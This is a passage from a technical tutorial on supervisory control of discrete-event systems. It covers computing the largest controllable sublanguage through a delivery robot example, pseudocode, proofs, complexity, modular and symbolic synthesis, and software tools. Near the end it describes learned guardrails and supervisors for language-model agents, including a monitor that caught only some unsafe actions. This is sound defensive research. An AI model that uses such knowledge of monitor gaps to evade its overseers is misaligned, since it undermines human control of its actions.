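Ziller and Cury proposed a one-step formula for languages that are not prefix-closed, but it fails on the delivery robot example. The formula keeps a string of K if uncontrollable events cannot take the plant out of K̄ at any point along the string. For K = {ac, audc, bc}, it removes audc but keeps ac, because au is in K̄. The result, {ac, bc}, is not controllable. Removing audc leaves au with no way to finish, but the formula does not account for this because it checks against the original K̄. The algorithm in the same paper also deletes states that lose their last way forward,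 and it correctly returns {bc} here. According to a note added to the paper, the algorithm too may sometimes need to repeat a step.

The formula for prefix-closed languages has a parallel in topology, where the interior of a set is what remains after removing the closure of everything outside it. *A Topological Approach for Computing Supremal Sublanguages for Some Language Equations* (Lin and Su, 2021) uses this parallel to compute several kinds of largest sublanguage by the same method. The method enlarges the set of forbidden strings until that set satisfies the required conditions, then keeps the remaining strings.

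### Changing the specification or the model

If K₁ ⊆ K₂, then sup C(K₁) ⊆ sup C(K₂), because every controllable sublanguage of K₁ is also one of K₂. Relaxing a specification therefore never shrinks its largest enforceable part, though it may not enlarge it either. For the delivery robot, relaxing the specification from {bc} to {ac, audc, bc} leaves the largest enforceable part as {bc}.

Enlarging Σu has the opposite effect. Controllability must then hold for more events, so C(K) may lose languages but cannot gain any, and the union can only shrink or stay the same. The table shows this for the robot's K.

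| Uncontrollable events Σu | sup C(K) |
|---|---|
| none | {ac, audc, bc} |
| v (fall) | {ac, bc} |
| u, v (door closes, fall) | {bc} |
| a, u, v (enter the shortcut, door closes, fall) | ∅ |

In the second row, the supervisor can hold the door open, so the robot may use the shortcut. In the last row, the supervisor cannot keep the robot out of the shortcut, so the result is empty. This is why "uncontrollable" is the safer label when the modeller is unsure.

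Adding strings to the plant while K stays the same also shrinks the result or leaves it unchanged, because uncontrollable events can then lead out of K̄ in more ways. A plant model that omits something the real system can do, such as the robot's fall, may therefore give a result that is too large.

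## Computing it for a finite automaton, step by step

When finite automata describe both the plant and the specification, a program can find the largest enforceable part of the specification by deleting states from the product of the two automata. It first deletes the states that already violate the specification. Then it deletes the states from which no supervisor could both prevent a violation and keep a marked state within reach. Each deletion can make other states fail this test, so the program repeats it until it finds no more states to delete. The supervisor blocks the controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a deleted one.

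The product has to include the violations so that the program can find the uncontrollable events that cause them. We therefore add one unmarked "dump" state to H, the automaton from the controllability test that generates exactly K̄. If an event has no transition from a state of H, we add one from that state to the dump state. Every event in the dump state leads back to it. The product of the plant G with this completed H generates all of L(G). A product state (q, x) is forbidden if x is the dump state, and marked if q and x are both marked.

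```
Input: plant G, completed automaton H, uncontrollable events Σu

 1  P := product of G and H
 2  Y := all states of P that are not forbidden
 3  repeat
 4      while an uncontrollable event leads from some p in Y to outside Y
 5          delete p from Y
 6      B := states of Y with no path inside Y to a marked state
 7      delete B from Y
 8  until B is empty
 9  if the starting state is not in Y, return "no supervisor"
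10  for each p in Y
11      V(p) := controllable events that lead from p to outside Y
12  return V
```

The loop can stop as soon as B is empty, because lines 4 and 5 have already dealt with the uncontrollable events and Y has not changed since.

Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) prove in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* that if K ⊆ Lm(G) is Lm-closed, the most permissive supervisor for the plant and K is also the most permissive nonblocking supervisor for the product, with no separate specification. Forbidden pairs cannot reach a marked state, so line 6 would delete them even if line 2 did not.

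### The delivery robot

The robot's product has seven states. Six pair a plant state with its copy in H, and the seventh pairs the fallen state X with the dump state, so we can name each product state after its plant state.

| Round | Kind of deletion | State deleted | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | forbidden | X | K does not allow a fall | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | uncontrollable event | 3 | v leads to X | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
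| 1 | no path to a marked state | 2 | its only event, d, leads to 3 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 | uncontrollable event | 1 | u leads to 2 | 0, 4, 5 |
| 2 | no path to a marked state | none | 0 and 4 can still reach 5 | 0, 4, 5 |

The remaining automaton marks {bc}, which is sup C(K). The only controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one is a at state 0, so the supervisor blocks a there and blocks nothing else.

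After the first round the automaton marks {ac, bc}, and after the second it marks {bc}. These are the languages K₁ and K₂ that Wonham and Ramadge's operator Ω produced for the same K. The two calculations do not always match round for round, because lines 4 and 5 follow a chain of uncontrollable events back to its beginning in one round, while Ω goes back one event at a time.

If only safety matters, the program can skip lines 6 and 7. It deletes X, then 3, and stops because no uncontrollable event leads from 0, 1, 2, 4 or 5 to a deleted state. The result is the supervisor for sup C(K̄), which blocks only d at state 2 and can leave the robot stuck there.

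### Why the answer is correct

The algorithm stops because every round except the last deletes at least one state, and the product has finitely many states. Let Z be the set of states left at the end. If Z contains the starting state, let M* be the language that the remaining automaton marks; otherwise let M* be empty. We have to show that M* is a controllable sublanguage of K and that it contains every other controllable sublanguage of K.

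For the first part, M* lies inside K because a marked pair is marked in H. Every state in Z has a path inside Z to a marked state, so every string that the remaining automaton can generate is a prefix of a string in M*. No uncontrollable event leads out of Z, so if the plant allows an uncontrollable event after such a prefix, the extended string is also a prefix of a string in M*, which makes M* controllable.

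For the second part, take any nonempty controllable sublanguage M of K, and let R be the set of product states that strings in M̄ reach. The algorithm never deletes a state in R. To see this, suppose it has deleted none so far, and take a state p in R and a string s in M̄ that reaches p.

- Line 2 keeps p, because s is in K̄ and so does not lead to the dump state.
- Lines 4 and 5 keep p. If the plant allows an uncontrollable event σ after s, then sσ is in M̄ because M is controllable, so σ leads to another state in R.
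- Lines 6 and 7 keep p, because some continuation of s is in M. The path it follows stays inside R and ends in a marked state.

So R lies inside Z, and every string in M still leads from the starting state to a marked state. M is therefore contained in M*. If the algorithm deletes the starting state, no such M can exist, since ε is a prefix of every string and leads to the starting state, so sup C(K) is empty.

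The proof does not depend on the order of the deletions, so a program may delete states in any order as long as it continues until neither rule applies.

### Why plant states are not enough

For the delivery robot, we could have deleted states from the plant itself, but that doesn't work for a specification that depends on history, such as the fix-then-sell rule for the printer.

Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine with two states, idle and working. Pressing the button (c) takes it from idle to working. While working, it can grind (g) or brew (b) any number of times, and pressing the button again has no effect. Pouring the coffee (r) returns it to idle. Only c is uncontrollable. The specification allows two recipes: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times.

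The plant is in the state "working" throughout the recipe, so no set of deletions and blocked events on the plant's two states can enforce "grind first". Deleting "working" would prevent the machine from making coffee. Keeping it and blocking b there would prevent brewing, and leaving b enabled would allow the machine to brew before it has ground any beans.

The specification automaton counts the steps, so the product has a different state for each stage of a recipe. After c, the supervisor blocks b and r. After cg, it blocks only r, because the machine may grind again or start brewing. After cgg, it blocks g and r. In this product the algorithm deletes only the forbidden states, since a supervisor can enforce the specification exactly as written.

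If grinding were uncontrollable, the algorithm would find no supervisor. It would first delete the state after cgg, because a third g violates both recipes. It would then delete the state after cg, since g leads from there to the deleted state, and the state after c for the same reason. Finally, it would delete the idle state, because the supervisor can't stop a customer from pressing the button.

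Ehlers and colleagues prove that the most permissive supervisor's decision depends only on the current product state, so the supervisor can be a table with one row for each remaining product state. At run time, the supervisor updates the current state after every event and looks up which events to block.

### Running time

As before, the plant has m states and the specification has n, so the product has at most mn pairs, not counting forbidden ones. We treat the number of events as fixed.

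If K is prefix-closed, every remaining state counts as marked, and lines 6 and 7 never delete anything. The program can then work backwards from the forbidden pairs. When it deletes a state, it checks only the uncontrollable transitions into that state, so it handles each transition once. The total time is at most proportional to mn.

In the general case, Ehlers and colleagues give a bound proportional to m²n². The extra factor of mn comes from repeating the search for marked states. One search takes time proportional to mn, but deleting states can cut others off from the marked states, so the program has to search again in the next round. Each round may delete very few states, so there may be nearly as many rounds as pairs. With a thousand states in each automaton, the product can have a million pairs, and the bound rises from about a million steps to about a trillion.

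The number of rounds can grow with the length of the plant. Suppose an uncontrollable event u and a controllable event c alternate in a long chain, with a marked state after each c, and the specification forbids only the last u. The first round deletes the marked state before that u, because u is uncontrollable. It also deletes the state before that one, which can no longer reach a marked state. The u from the preceding marked state now leads to a deleted state, so the next round deletes that marked state and the state before it. Each round deletes two states in this way until the whole chain is gone.

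*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a supervisor placed between an AI agent's reasoning and its actions. It gives the same kind of bound for a Petri net, whose states are markings and whose events are transitions. With |Q| markings and |T| transitions, each deletion step checks at most |Q||T| moves. Until the set is stable, at least one of any two consecutive steps deletes a marking, so the calculation takes O(|Q|²|T|) time.

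For the chain of u and c, a program could avoid the repeated searches by storing the number of remaining transitions out of each state and deleting an unmarked state when its count falls to zero. This takes time proportional to mn, but it fails if unmarked states form a loop. Each state in the loop still has a transition to the next, even when none of them can reach a marked state any more. Ehlers and colleagues note that the faster bound also holds when every cycle in the plant contains a marked state, which rules out such loops.

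In an older paper, *On the Supremal Lm-closed and the Supremal Lm-closed and L-controllable Sublanguages*, Ziller and Cury quote a smaller bound for the general case, which comes to mn for a fixed set of events. That is enough for one round, but not for a number of rounds that grows with the product.

Both bounds are in terms of the sizes of the finished automata. A separate difficulty is that the number of states in a plant can grow exponentially with the number of components.

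### The calculation as a game

We can also read the algorithm as solving a game between the supervisor and the plant. Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck describe this game in *An Efficient Algorithm for the Computation of the Controllability Prefix of ∗-Languages*. In each turn, the supervisor chooses which controllable events to enable. The plant then executes one event, either an enabled one or any uncontrollable event possible in the current state. The supervisor wins if a marked state stays reachable throughout the game. A state is winning if the supervisor can guarantee a win from there, whatever the plant does.

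In the game between the supervisor and the plant, the supervisor can block any of the plant's moves except the uncontrollable events. In the robot example, the supervisor loses from state 1 because it cannot block u, and it loses from state 2 whether or not it blocks d. It wins from state 0 by blocking a.

The winning states are exactly the states in Z. From a state in Z, the supervisor wins by blocking every controllable event that leads out of Z. No uncontrollable event leads out of Z, so the game stays in Z, where every state has a path to a marked state. Conversely, suppose the supervisor has a winning strategy from some state, and collect all the states the game can visit under it. Uncontrollable events never leave this collection, and each state in it has a path inside it to a marked state. By the same argument as for R, the algorithm deletes none of them.

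Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck write the winning region as a single formula with two nested fixpoints:

Z = νY. μX. (pre∃(X) ∪ Qm) ∩ pre∀(Y)

Here pre∃(X) is the set of states from which at least one event leads into X, pre∀(Y) is the set of states from which every possible uncontrollable event leads into Y, and Qm is the set of marked states. The symbol μX means starting with the empty set and adding states until nothing changes. This inner calculation works backwards from the marked states, as the search in line 6 does. The symbol νY means starting with all states and removing some until nothing changes, as the outer loop does.

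If only safety matters, one fixpoint is enough. *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018) states that such a safety game can be solved in time linear in the number of states plus transitions, which agrees with the faster bound above. Solving the same game also produces some of the shields that restrict learning agents.

In the nonblocking game, the supervisor must ensure safety whatever the plant does, but it only has to keep completion of the task possible. Suppose pedestrians can delay the robot on the long way, through an uncontrollable event that leads from state 4 back to state 4. State 4 is still winning, because the delivery c remains possible after every delay. If the supervisor had to guarantee a delivery, state 4 would be losing, since the pedestrians might never stop coming.

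The game is also useful when the starting state is not a winning one. The usual programs then return an empty automaton, which doesn't show the designer what to change. Moor, Schmidt and Schmuck keep the winning states and call the strings that lead to them the controllability prefix. If the plant begins with one of these strings, a supervisor can still enforce the specification from then on. In one of their examples no supervisor exists, but the controllable event α leads to a winning state. A designer refining the plant model can therefore ignore everything after α and examine the strings β and βββ instead. The nested fixpoint finds all the winning states in time quadratic in the number of product states, whereas a separate calculation from each state would take cubic time.

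### How reactive synthesis differs

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called reactive synthesis, which is to construct a program that reads inputs and sets outputs at every step, forever, so that a logical formula holds whatever the inputs are. Supervisory control and reactive synthesis both solve games by computing fixpoints, but their goals differ.

Supervisory control models the plant separately from the specification, whereas reactive synthesis often has only a formula, which must also describe the environment. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee controller that must grind for two steps after each button press, then brew for three steps without grinding. No program can satisfy this specification, because the customer may press the button in two successive steps. The second press would then require grinding in the third step, when the first press forbids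 it. In the supervisory model, the plant ignores presses while the machine is working. In the formula, the designer has to allow a delay or add the assumption that nobody presses the button at the wrong time.

When such an assumption is written into the formula "if the assumption holds, then the specification holds", a program can satisfy the formula by making the assumption fail. Suppose the robot's designer assumes that the doorway is clear again and again. A controller that parks the robot in the doorway satisfies the formula even if the robot never does its task. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017), in *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*, point out that supervisory control excludes such solutions, because the plant and the supervisor must both remain able to meet their goals. This requirement makes the calculation harder. For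 the infinite behaviours and type of automaton they consider, the standard reactive algorithm needs three nested fixpoints and the supervisory one needs four. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) shows that an existing class of games, called obliging games, captures the stricter requirement and can be solved as ordinary games on a larger graph.

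The other large difference is that reactive synthesis usually has no most permissive solution. Suppose the delivery robot may circle the block any number of times before it sets off, and the specification says that it must eventually deliver. Any controller that limits the number of laps is less permissive than one with a higher limit, but a controller with no limit would let the robot circle forever, which violates the specification. This problem does not arise under the nonblocking requirement, because a robot that circles forever still meets it as long as it could deliver at any time.

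Ehlers and colleagues translate the nonblocking problem into reactive synthesis with the formula AG EF acc, which requires that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches a marked state. If any strategy satisfies a formula of this form, a most permissive one exists, and it depends only on the current state. The translated model adds states that record the supervisor's choice. With k controllable events, it has k + 2 states for each original one, so the robot's seven states become 42.

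Someone who needs only a working supervisor may prefer a method that does not seek the most permissive one. Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues use reactive synthesis and planning software to find such supervisors in *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) notes that their supervisor enables at most one controllable event in each state, so it usually permits less than the supremal solution. A learning agent that is supposed to choose among the permitted actions would therefore have almost no choice.

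### Implementation errors and their symptoms

The algorithm is short, but several small mistakes produce an incorrect supervisor that looks reasonable. The delivery robot is a good first test because many of these mistakes change its result.

| Mistake | States left | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Running the loop only once | 0, 1, 4, 5 | u leads from state 1 to a state missing from the supervisor's table |
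| Using H without the dump state, and looking for uncontrollable events only in the product | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | the supervisor blocks nothing, and the robot can fall |
| Losing the marking, so that no state is marked | none | the program finds no supervisor for any specification |
| Marking every state that is not forbidden | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 | the robot can get stuck behind the closed door |
| Treating all events as uncontrollable in line 4 | 4, 5 | the program finds no supervisor, although the long way is safe |

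Running the loop only once also fails if the program checks for blocked states before it checks the uncontrollable events. It finds no blocked states, then deletes state 3 and stops, which leaves the supervisor for safety alone.

To catch the first mistake in the table, the program can check in line 11 all events that lead out of Y, not only the controllable ones. If any of them is uncontrollable, the loop ended too early.

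The mistake of counting exits is harder to notice, because it gives the right answer in the original robot example. It gives the wrong answer if we add a controllable event w, from state 2 back to itself, that lets the robot turn around in front of the closed door. After the program deletes state 3, state 2 still has an exit, so a program that counts exits keeps it. State 1 then stays too, and the robot can turn around there forever. Ziller and Cury acknowledge this flaw in the note on their algorithm. They correct it by searching for states that can no longer reach a marked state, adding them to the list of bad states and processing the list again.

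The pseudocode in an appendix to Ehlers and colleagues has the same gap. It checks only for states whose successors are all bad, so a loop of unmarked states survives. It also exempts marked states from the check on uncontrollable events, and an example in the paper's main text shows why this is wrong. The plant produces an uncontrollable u, then a controllable c, then u again, and the specification allows only uc. The main text is right that no supervisor works, because allowing c leads to the forbidden second u, and blocking c leaves the system stuck after the first u. But the state after uc is marked, so the appendix's algorithm keeps it and returns a supervisor that blocks nothing. The main text describes the standard algorithm correctly and is the better guide for writing a program.

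Marking can also go wrong when K is not Lm-closed, as in the example of the two idle machines, and the supervisor cannot do its own marking. In their paper on Lm-closed sublanguages, Ziller and Cury show that the designer can first take the largest Lm-closed part of K and then the largest controllable part of that. In the product, this means forbidding from the start every pair with a marked plant state and an unmarked state of H.

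Combining two supervisors by allowing every event that either allows can lead to a different mistake. Suppose only safety matters. One supervisor blocks the shortcut, so it has no rule about the stairs, which the robot never reaches under its control. The other allows the shortcut but blocks the stairs. Each is safe alone, but the combination allows both, so the robot can fall. Ehlers and colleagues avoid this by making each supervisor block all controllable events after any string it would have prevented. The combination then allows exactly the strings that at least one supervisor allows.

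*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists four properties to test in a computed supervisor: it meets all the requirements, blocks only controllable events, never prevents the system from reaching a marked state, and restricts no more than necessary. If the result lies inside K, running the controllability test on it with the original plant covers the first two. A backward search from the marked states covers the third.

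The fourth is the hardest to test, because a supervisor that is too strict can pass all the other checks. On a small product, a program can directly test every set of states that contains the start. The union of the sets that pass, restricted to states that the system can still reach, should match the reachable part of the algorithm's answer. A tester comparing two programs should compare the languages they allow and not their lists of blocked events, because two correct lists can differ, for example if one includes events that cannot occur at that point.

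## Computing it when the system has many components

The algorithm works on the product automaton, which can be far too large to build. Engineers usually model each robot, door or sensor as a small automaton, then combine the automata by parallel composition. Components that share an event must execute it together, and each component executes its other events on its own. A state of the whole plant is a list of the components' current states, so ten components with ten states each can give 10¹⁰ plant states. Storing one byte for each takes ten gigabytes, and the quadratic bound on the running time is 10²⁰ steps.

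Rules multiply the number of states in the product in the same way. Ten rules with three states each can enlarge it by a further factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, found that a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist when the plant has m components or the specification is the intersection of n rules. They concluded that, in general, the state space grows exponentially in m + n.

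Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) proved a sharper result in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*. Given a list of plant components and one specification automaton, deciding whether some supervisor can make the plant produce exactly the specification is PSPACE-complete, even if the specification is prefix-closed and the supervisor sees every event. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

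The difficulty is the number of strings a program may have to try. It needs little memory, because it can follow a string while storing only the current state of each component. In the proof, each component checks one small stretch of a computer's memory from one step to the next. Together, the components allow a certain string only if the whole computation is valid and ends in acceptance. Every component is small, but finding out whether they allow that string amounts to running the computation.

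The proof uses only uncontrollable events, so a supervisor can't block anything. Any nonempty enforceable part of a prefix-closed specification must then contain everything the plant can do. Even deciding whether sup C(K) is empty is therefore PSPACE-hard when the plant is given as a list of components.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of components and rules stays below a fixed limit. Even then, the computation can be very large, because ten components with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ combined states. These are worst-case results, though, and real systems often have structure that a program can use.

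### A separate supervisor for each rule

One way to use that structure is to compute a supervisor for each rule and run them all together, so that an event can occur only if every supervisor allows it. For prefix-closed specifications, this loses nothing:

sup C(K₁ ∩ K₂) = sup C(K₁) ∩ sup C(K₂)

The language sup C(K₁ ∩ K₂) is contained in sup C(K₁) ∩ sup C(K₂) because it is a controllable sublanguage of both K₁ and K₂. If K₁ and K₂ are prefix-closed, then so are sup C(K₁) and sup C(K₂), and an intersection of prefix-closed controllable languages is controllable. Therefore sup C(K₁) ∩ sup C(K₂) is a controllable sublanguage of K₁ ∩ K₂, so it is contained in sup C(K₁ ∩ K₂) and the two are equal.

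With a plant of 1,000 states and ten rules of ten states each, a single calculation could involve 10¹³ product states, whereas a separate calculation for each rule involves at most 10,000.

The formula can fail when the system also has to be able to finish. Suppose the delivery robot's building replaces the dangerous stairs with a ramp (x) and a lift (y), either of which takes the robot safely to its customer. One rule forbids the lift and another forbids the ramp:

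K₁ = {ac, aux, bc}

K₂ = {ac, auy, bc}

Both languages are controllable, and each supervisor is nonblocking on its own. After the door closes, the first supervisor blocks the lift and allows the ramp, and the second does the opposite. Together they block both, so the robot is stuck. Intersecting the two separate answers gives {ac, bc}, which is not controllable. The correct answer for the combined rules is sup C({ac, bc}) = {bc}, which means the robot should never have entered the shortcut.

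The missing condition is that sup C(K₁) and sup C(K₂) be nonconflicting. As Moor and colleagues define the term, two languages are nonconflicting if every prefix they share is also a prefix of some string they share. Here au violates the condition, because it is a prefix of aux and of auy but not of ac or bc. When the condition is met, the intersection of the two languages is controllable and the formula holds. Prefix-closed languages are always nonconflicting.

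To test for conflict, a program runs the plant and the supervisors in parallel and searches backwards from the marked states. Any reachable state that the search misses is a conflict. This may require building the large product that the separate supervisors were meant to avoid. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, gives the complexity of this check. If nonblocking components share no events, their combination is always nonblocking. If they share exactly one event, such as the tick of a common clock, the check is NP-complete, and in general it is PSPACE-complete. However, Masopust cites a checker that handled several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers.

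When the check fails, the designer can add a coordinator, another supervisor that follows only the events needed to resolve the conflict. For the ramp and the lift, it would block event a. Komenda and Masopust (2014), in *Maximally Permissive Coordination Supervisory Control*, describe coordination as a compromise between purely separate supervisors and one global calculation. *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) notes that finding the smallest suitable set of events for the coordinator is NP-hard, and that using the smallest set sometimes leaves no solution.

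Each calculation can also leave out plant components that its rule does not mention. If the components share no events and the rules are prefix-closed, the result is still exact. If they do share events, a supervisor may be too strict, because an omitted component might have prevented an uncontrollable event that the supervisor guards against.

*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) reports computation times for a plant with four components, in a calculation that also accounted for hidden events. Each of the four local supervisors took less than three seconds to compute, while a single supervisor for the whole system took about 4,006 seconds. Together, the local supervisors allowed exactly the same behavior as the single one.

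The total size of the supervisors also depends on how the designer groups the components. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* arranges them in a tree and computes one supervisor for each node. Its example is part of a production cell, with six components and twelve requirements. One arm of a robot appears in many of the requirements, and treating that arm as a shared component of the whole system gave supervisors with 125,880 states in total. The robot also had many dependencies, so most of the other components still fell into one large subproblem. Treating the robot as a shared component within that subproblem reduced the total to 5,089 states.

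*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) gives conditions under which the model's dependency graph shows which parts may need synthesis. The other parts need no synthesis because the requirements as written already give a nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor.

### Storing sets of states as decision diagrams

Symbolic synthesis represents sets of states in the whole product by formulas, without listing the states individually. Each formula is true for exactly the states in its set and is stored as a binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD is a graph in which each node tests one yes-or-no variable and has one arrow for each answer. Following the arrows from the top leads to a final node labelled true or false. The program encodes each component's state in these variables, so a component with six states needs three variables.

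The algorithm is the same as before, but each step works on a whole set of states at once. To find the states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, the program combines the diagram for the deleted states with a diagram for the event's transitions. The result is exact, so it has every property of the ordinary result, including maximal permissiveness.

A diagram can be tiny even when the set it represents is enormous, but its size depends heavily on the order of the variables. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the formula "(a and b) or (c and d)". The diagram has four nodes if it tests the variables in the order a, b, c, d, and six if it tests them in the order a, c, b, d. With ten such pairs, it has 20 nodes if it tests the two members of each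 pair together, and 2,046 if it tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members. Programs therefore try to place closely related variables next to each other.

The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of running time. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses BDDs to synthesize robot supervisors, makes a similar point about the number of variables, because formulations of similar size can have very different BDDs.

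### Simplifying components before combining them

Compositional synthesis simplifies one component, combines it with another, simplifies the result, and repeats this until every component is included. To simplify, it usually hides events that no remaining component uses, then merges states that no longer need to be distinguished. The product stays small if each simplification removes enough states.

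Hiding the wrong event can produce an incorrect supervisor. In the original robot example, with the stairs, suppose we hide u, the door's closing, because no other component takes part in it. In the simplified model, the robot can always deliver after a, so a supervisor that disables the stairs appears to be nonblocking. But under that supervisor, the real robot gets stuck when the door closes.

Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013), in *Consistent Abstractions for the Purpose of Supervisory Control*, recall that abstractions from "natural observers" are suitable for nonblocking control. An observer hides events only if, whenever the simplified model can finish through some sequence of events, the real system can finish through the same sequence, with hidden events in between if necessary. Hiding u fails this test, because after au the real robot cannot deliver without first taking the stairs.

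An observer preserves the ability to finish, but the resulting supervisor may still be stricter than necessary because it can block only events that remain in the simplified model. Keeping the largest result requires a stronger condition, supervision equivalence, which means that replacing a component with its simplified version does not change what the most permissive supervisor allows. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) extends the compositional approach to goals written in temporal logic.

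### Software and industrial cases

Several programs carry out these calculations.

| Software | Type of model | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| libFAUDES | finite automata | the controllability test, and sup C(K) for prefix-closed or marked specifications |
| TCT | finite automata | a single supervisor for the whole system, without BDDs |
| Supremica | automata with variables | the controllability test with a witness, and a supervisor computed with BDDs |
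| CIF | automata with variables | a supervisor computed with BDDs, written as one extra condition for each controllable event |

In libFAUDES, the function SupConClosed handles prefix-closed specifications and SupConNB handles marked ones. According to FAU, both require the plant and the specification to have the same event set, so if a rule does not mention an event, the user has to add it to the rule's automaton as a loop at every state. FAU's manual dates version 2.32f to December 2024. CIF is part of the Eclipse toolkit ESCET, and IEEE CSS (2025) announced version 7.0 of the toolkit in its newsletter. According to TNO-ESI's *ESCET / CIF*, the toolkit supports simulation, verification and code generation as well as synthesis.

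Hendriks and colleagues timed version 4.0 of the toolkit on 23 models, using a laptop and the default settings. Across three of these models, the running time depended only weakly on the number of states.

| System | States without a supervisor | States under supervision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algera bridge, a movable road bridge | 5.9 × 10³³ | 9.6 × 10²⁸ | 0.30 s |
| Lock III, a waterway lock in Tilburg | 6.0 × 10³² | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.73 s |
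| Wafer scanner with one production wafer | 5.3 × 10⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴ | 97 s |

The bridge model has 80 plant automata and 214 events, and its supervisor has to keep the bridge safe even when sensors fail. The model has about 10²⁸ times as many states as the model of the wafer scanner, a machine for making computer chips, but computing its supervisor took less than a hundredth of the time.

The wafer scanner also shows the method's limits. With tuned settings, Hendriks and colleagues reduced the computation time for one production wafer to about four seconds. Two wafers took about ten minutes, and three took more than eight hours. With four, the program either ran out of memory or was still running after 100 hours, and the full machine needs seven. They found that computing separate supervisors in a tree can help, but not enough for the most complex models. They also warn that the benchmarks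 come largely from their own community and industrial partners, and that they tuned parts of the software on many of the same models. Times for an unfamiliar system may be worse.

### When the exact set is out of reach

If the exact calculation takes too long, stopping it early is not safe. Uncontrollable events may still lead out of the remaining set, as they did when the delivery robot's loop ran only once.

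A smaller set can be safe, however. In the game, the supervisor wins by blocking every controllable event that leads out of the winning set. The same strategy works for any set that contains the starting state, contains no forbidden state, has no uncontrollable event leading out of it, and contains a path from each of its states to a marked state. If only safety matters, the last condition is unnecessary. Checking these conditions does not require knowing the largest set.

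One way to obtain such a set is to explore only part of the product and treat every unexplored state as forbidden. If only safety matters for the robot, the largest safe set is {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}, but a program that has not explored the shortcut returns {0, 4, 5}. The robot is just as safe with the smaller set, but it cannot make the delivery through the open door that the larger set allows.

A learned approximation carries no such guarantee, because it can err in either direction. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail for agents built on large language models. They define its ideal safe set much as the safety game does, as all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. The agent's state z is an encoding of its recent observations and actions, and ℓ(s) measures how far the world state s is from failure. The value of z is the smallest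 such distance along a run, under the best possible policy:

V(z) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)

The safe set contains the states with V(z) ≥ 0. For a shopping agent with a budget, ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart. Nobody can list every text such an agent might read, so Pandya and colleagues fine-tune a small language model by reinforcement learning to estimate V. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the guardrail replaces the action with one from a learned recovery policy, whereas a supervisor could only block it.

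The training rule also averages over possible next states, and the average can stay positive despite a small chance of a fall, whereas the exact algorithm ignores probabilities.

In a simulated driving task, the learned recovery policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison policy, also trained by reinforcement learning but with access to the simulation's true state, failed in 13.2%. The guardrail's monitor rarely rejected an action from which recovery was possible, but it detected only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the guardrail overestimates its ability to recover.

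The guardrail was still useful. In a related task, it advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model, and stepped in only when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7% of runs to 25.4%. But a supervisor computed from a correct model would allow no failures of the kind it was built to prevent, provided the system started in its safe set.

With a finite model of the plant, a program can make a learned set safe by running the deletion algorithm on that set instead of on all the states that are not forbidden. The states that remain satisfy the conditions above, but the algorithm may delete every state. Designers usually have no such model for an agent that reads web pages, so they have to estimate the failure rate by testing. Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks also lack a simulator that reports unsafe outcomes reliably enough to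 train the guardrail.

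## Adapting the calculation when events are hidden, attacked or unmodelled

The calculation so far assumes that the supervisor sees every event, that its commands reach the plant unchanged, and that finite automata describe the plant and the specification completely. Real systems often break at least one of these assumptions. Sometimes there is still a single largest enforceable part, but finding it takes a different method. In other cases there are several maximal enforceable parts, and the designer has to choose between them.

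| What goes wrong | Is there still a single largest enforceable part? |
|---|---|
| The supervisor cannot see some events | not always |
| An attacker can undo the supervisor's blocking | yes, but it may be smaller |
| An attacker can alter sensor readings | not always |
| The engineer has data but no plant model | yes, for the given data |
| The specification needs unlimited memory | yes, but a program may be unable to compute it |

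### Hidden events

Suppose a second robot can park in the customer's doorway (event h), and the delivery robot delivers by driving through it (event c). If the second robot is parked there, the two collide. No event follows c, so the plant can produce ε, h, c and hc. The specification forbids only the collision, which gives K = {ε, h, c}. The supervisor can disable either event, but it cannot observe h because the doorway has no sensor.

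With a sensor, the supervisor could enforce K by allowing both events at the start and blocking c after h. Without one, it can't tell the start from the moment after h, so it has to make the same decision in both. If it allows a delivery at the start, it also allows one after the second robot has parked.

To state this in general, let P be the function that erases hidden events from a string, so that P(h) = ε and P(hc) = c. Two strings s and s′ look alike if P(s) = P(s′). A prefix-closed language K is observable if, for all look-alike strings s and s′ in K and every event σ,

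if sσ ∈ K and s′σ ∈ L(G), then s′σ ∈ K.

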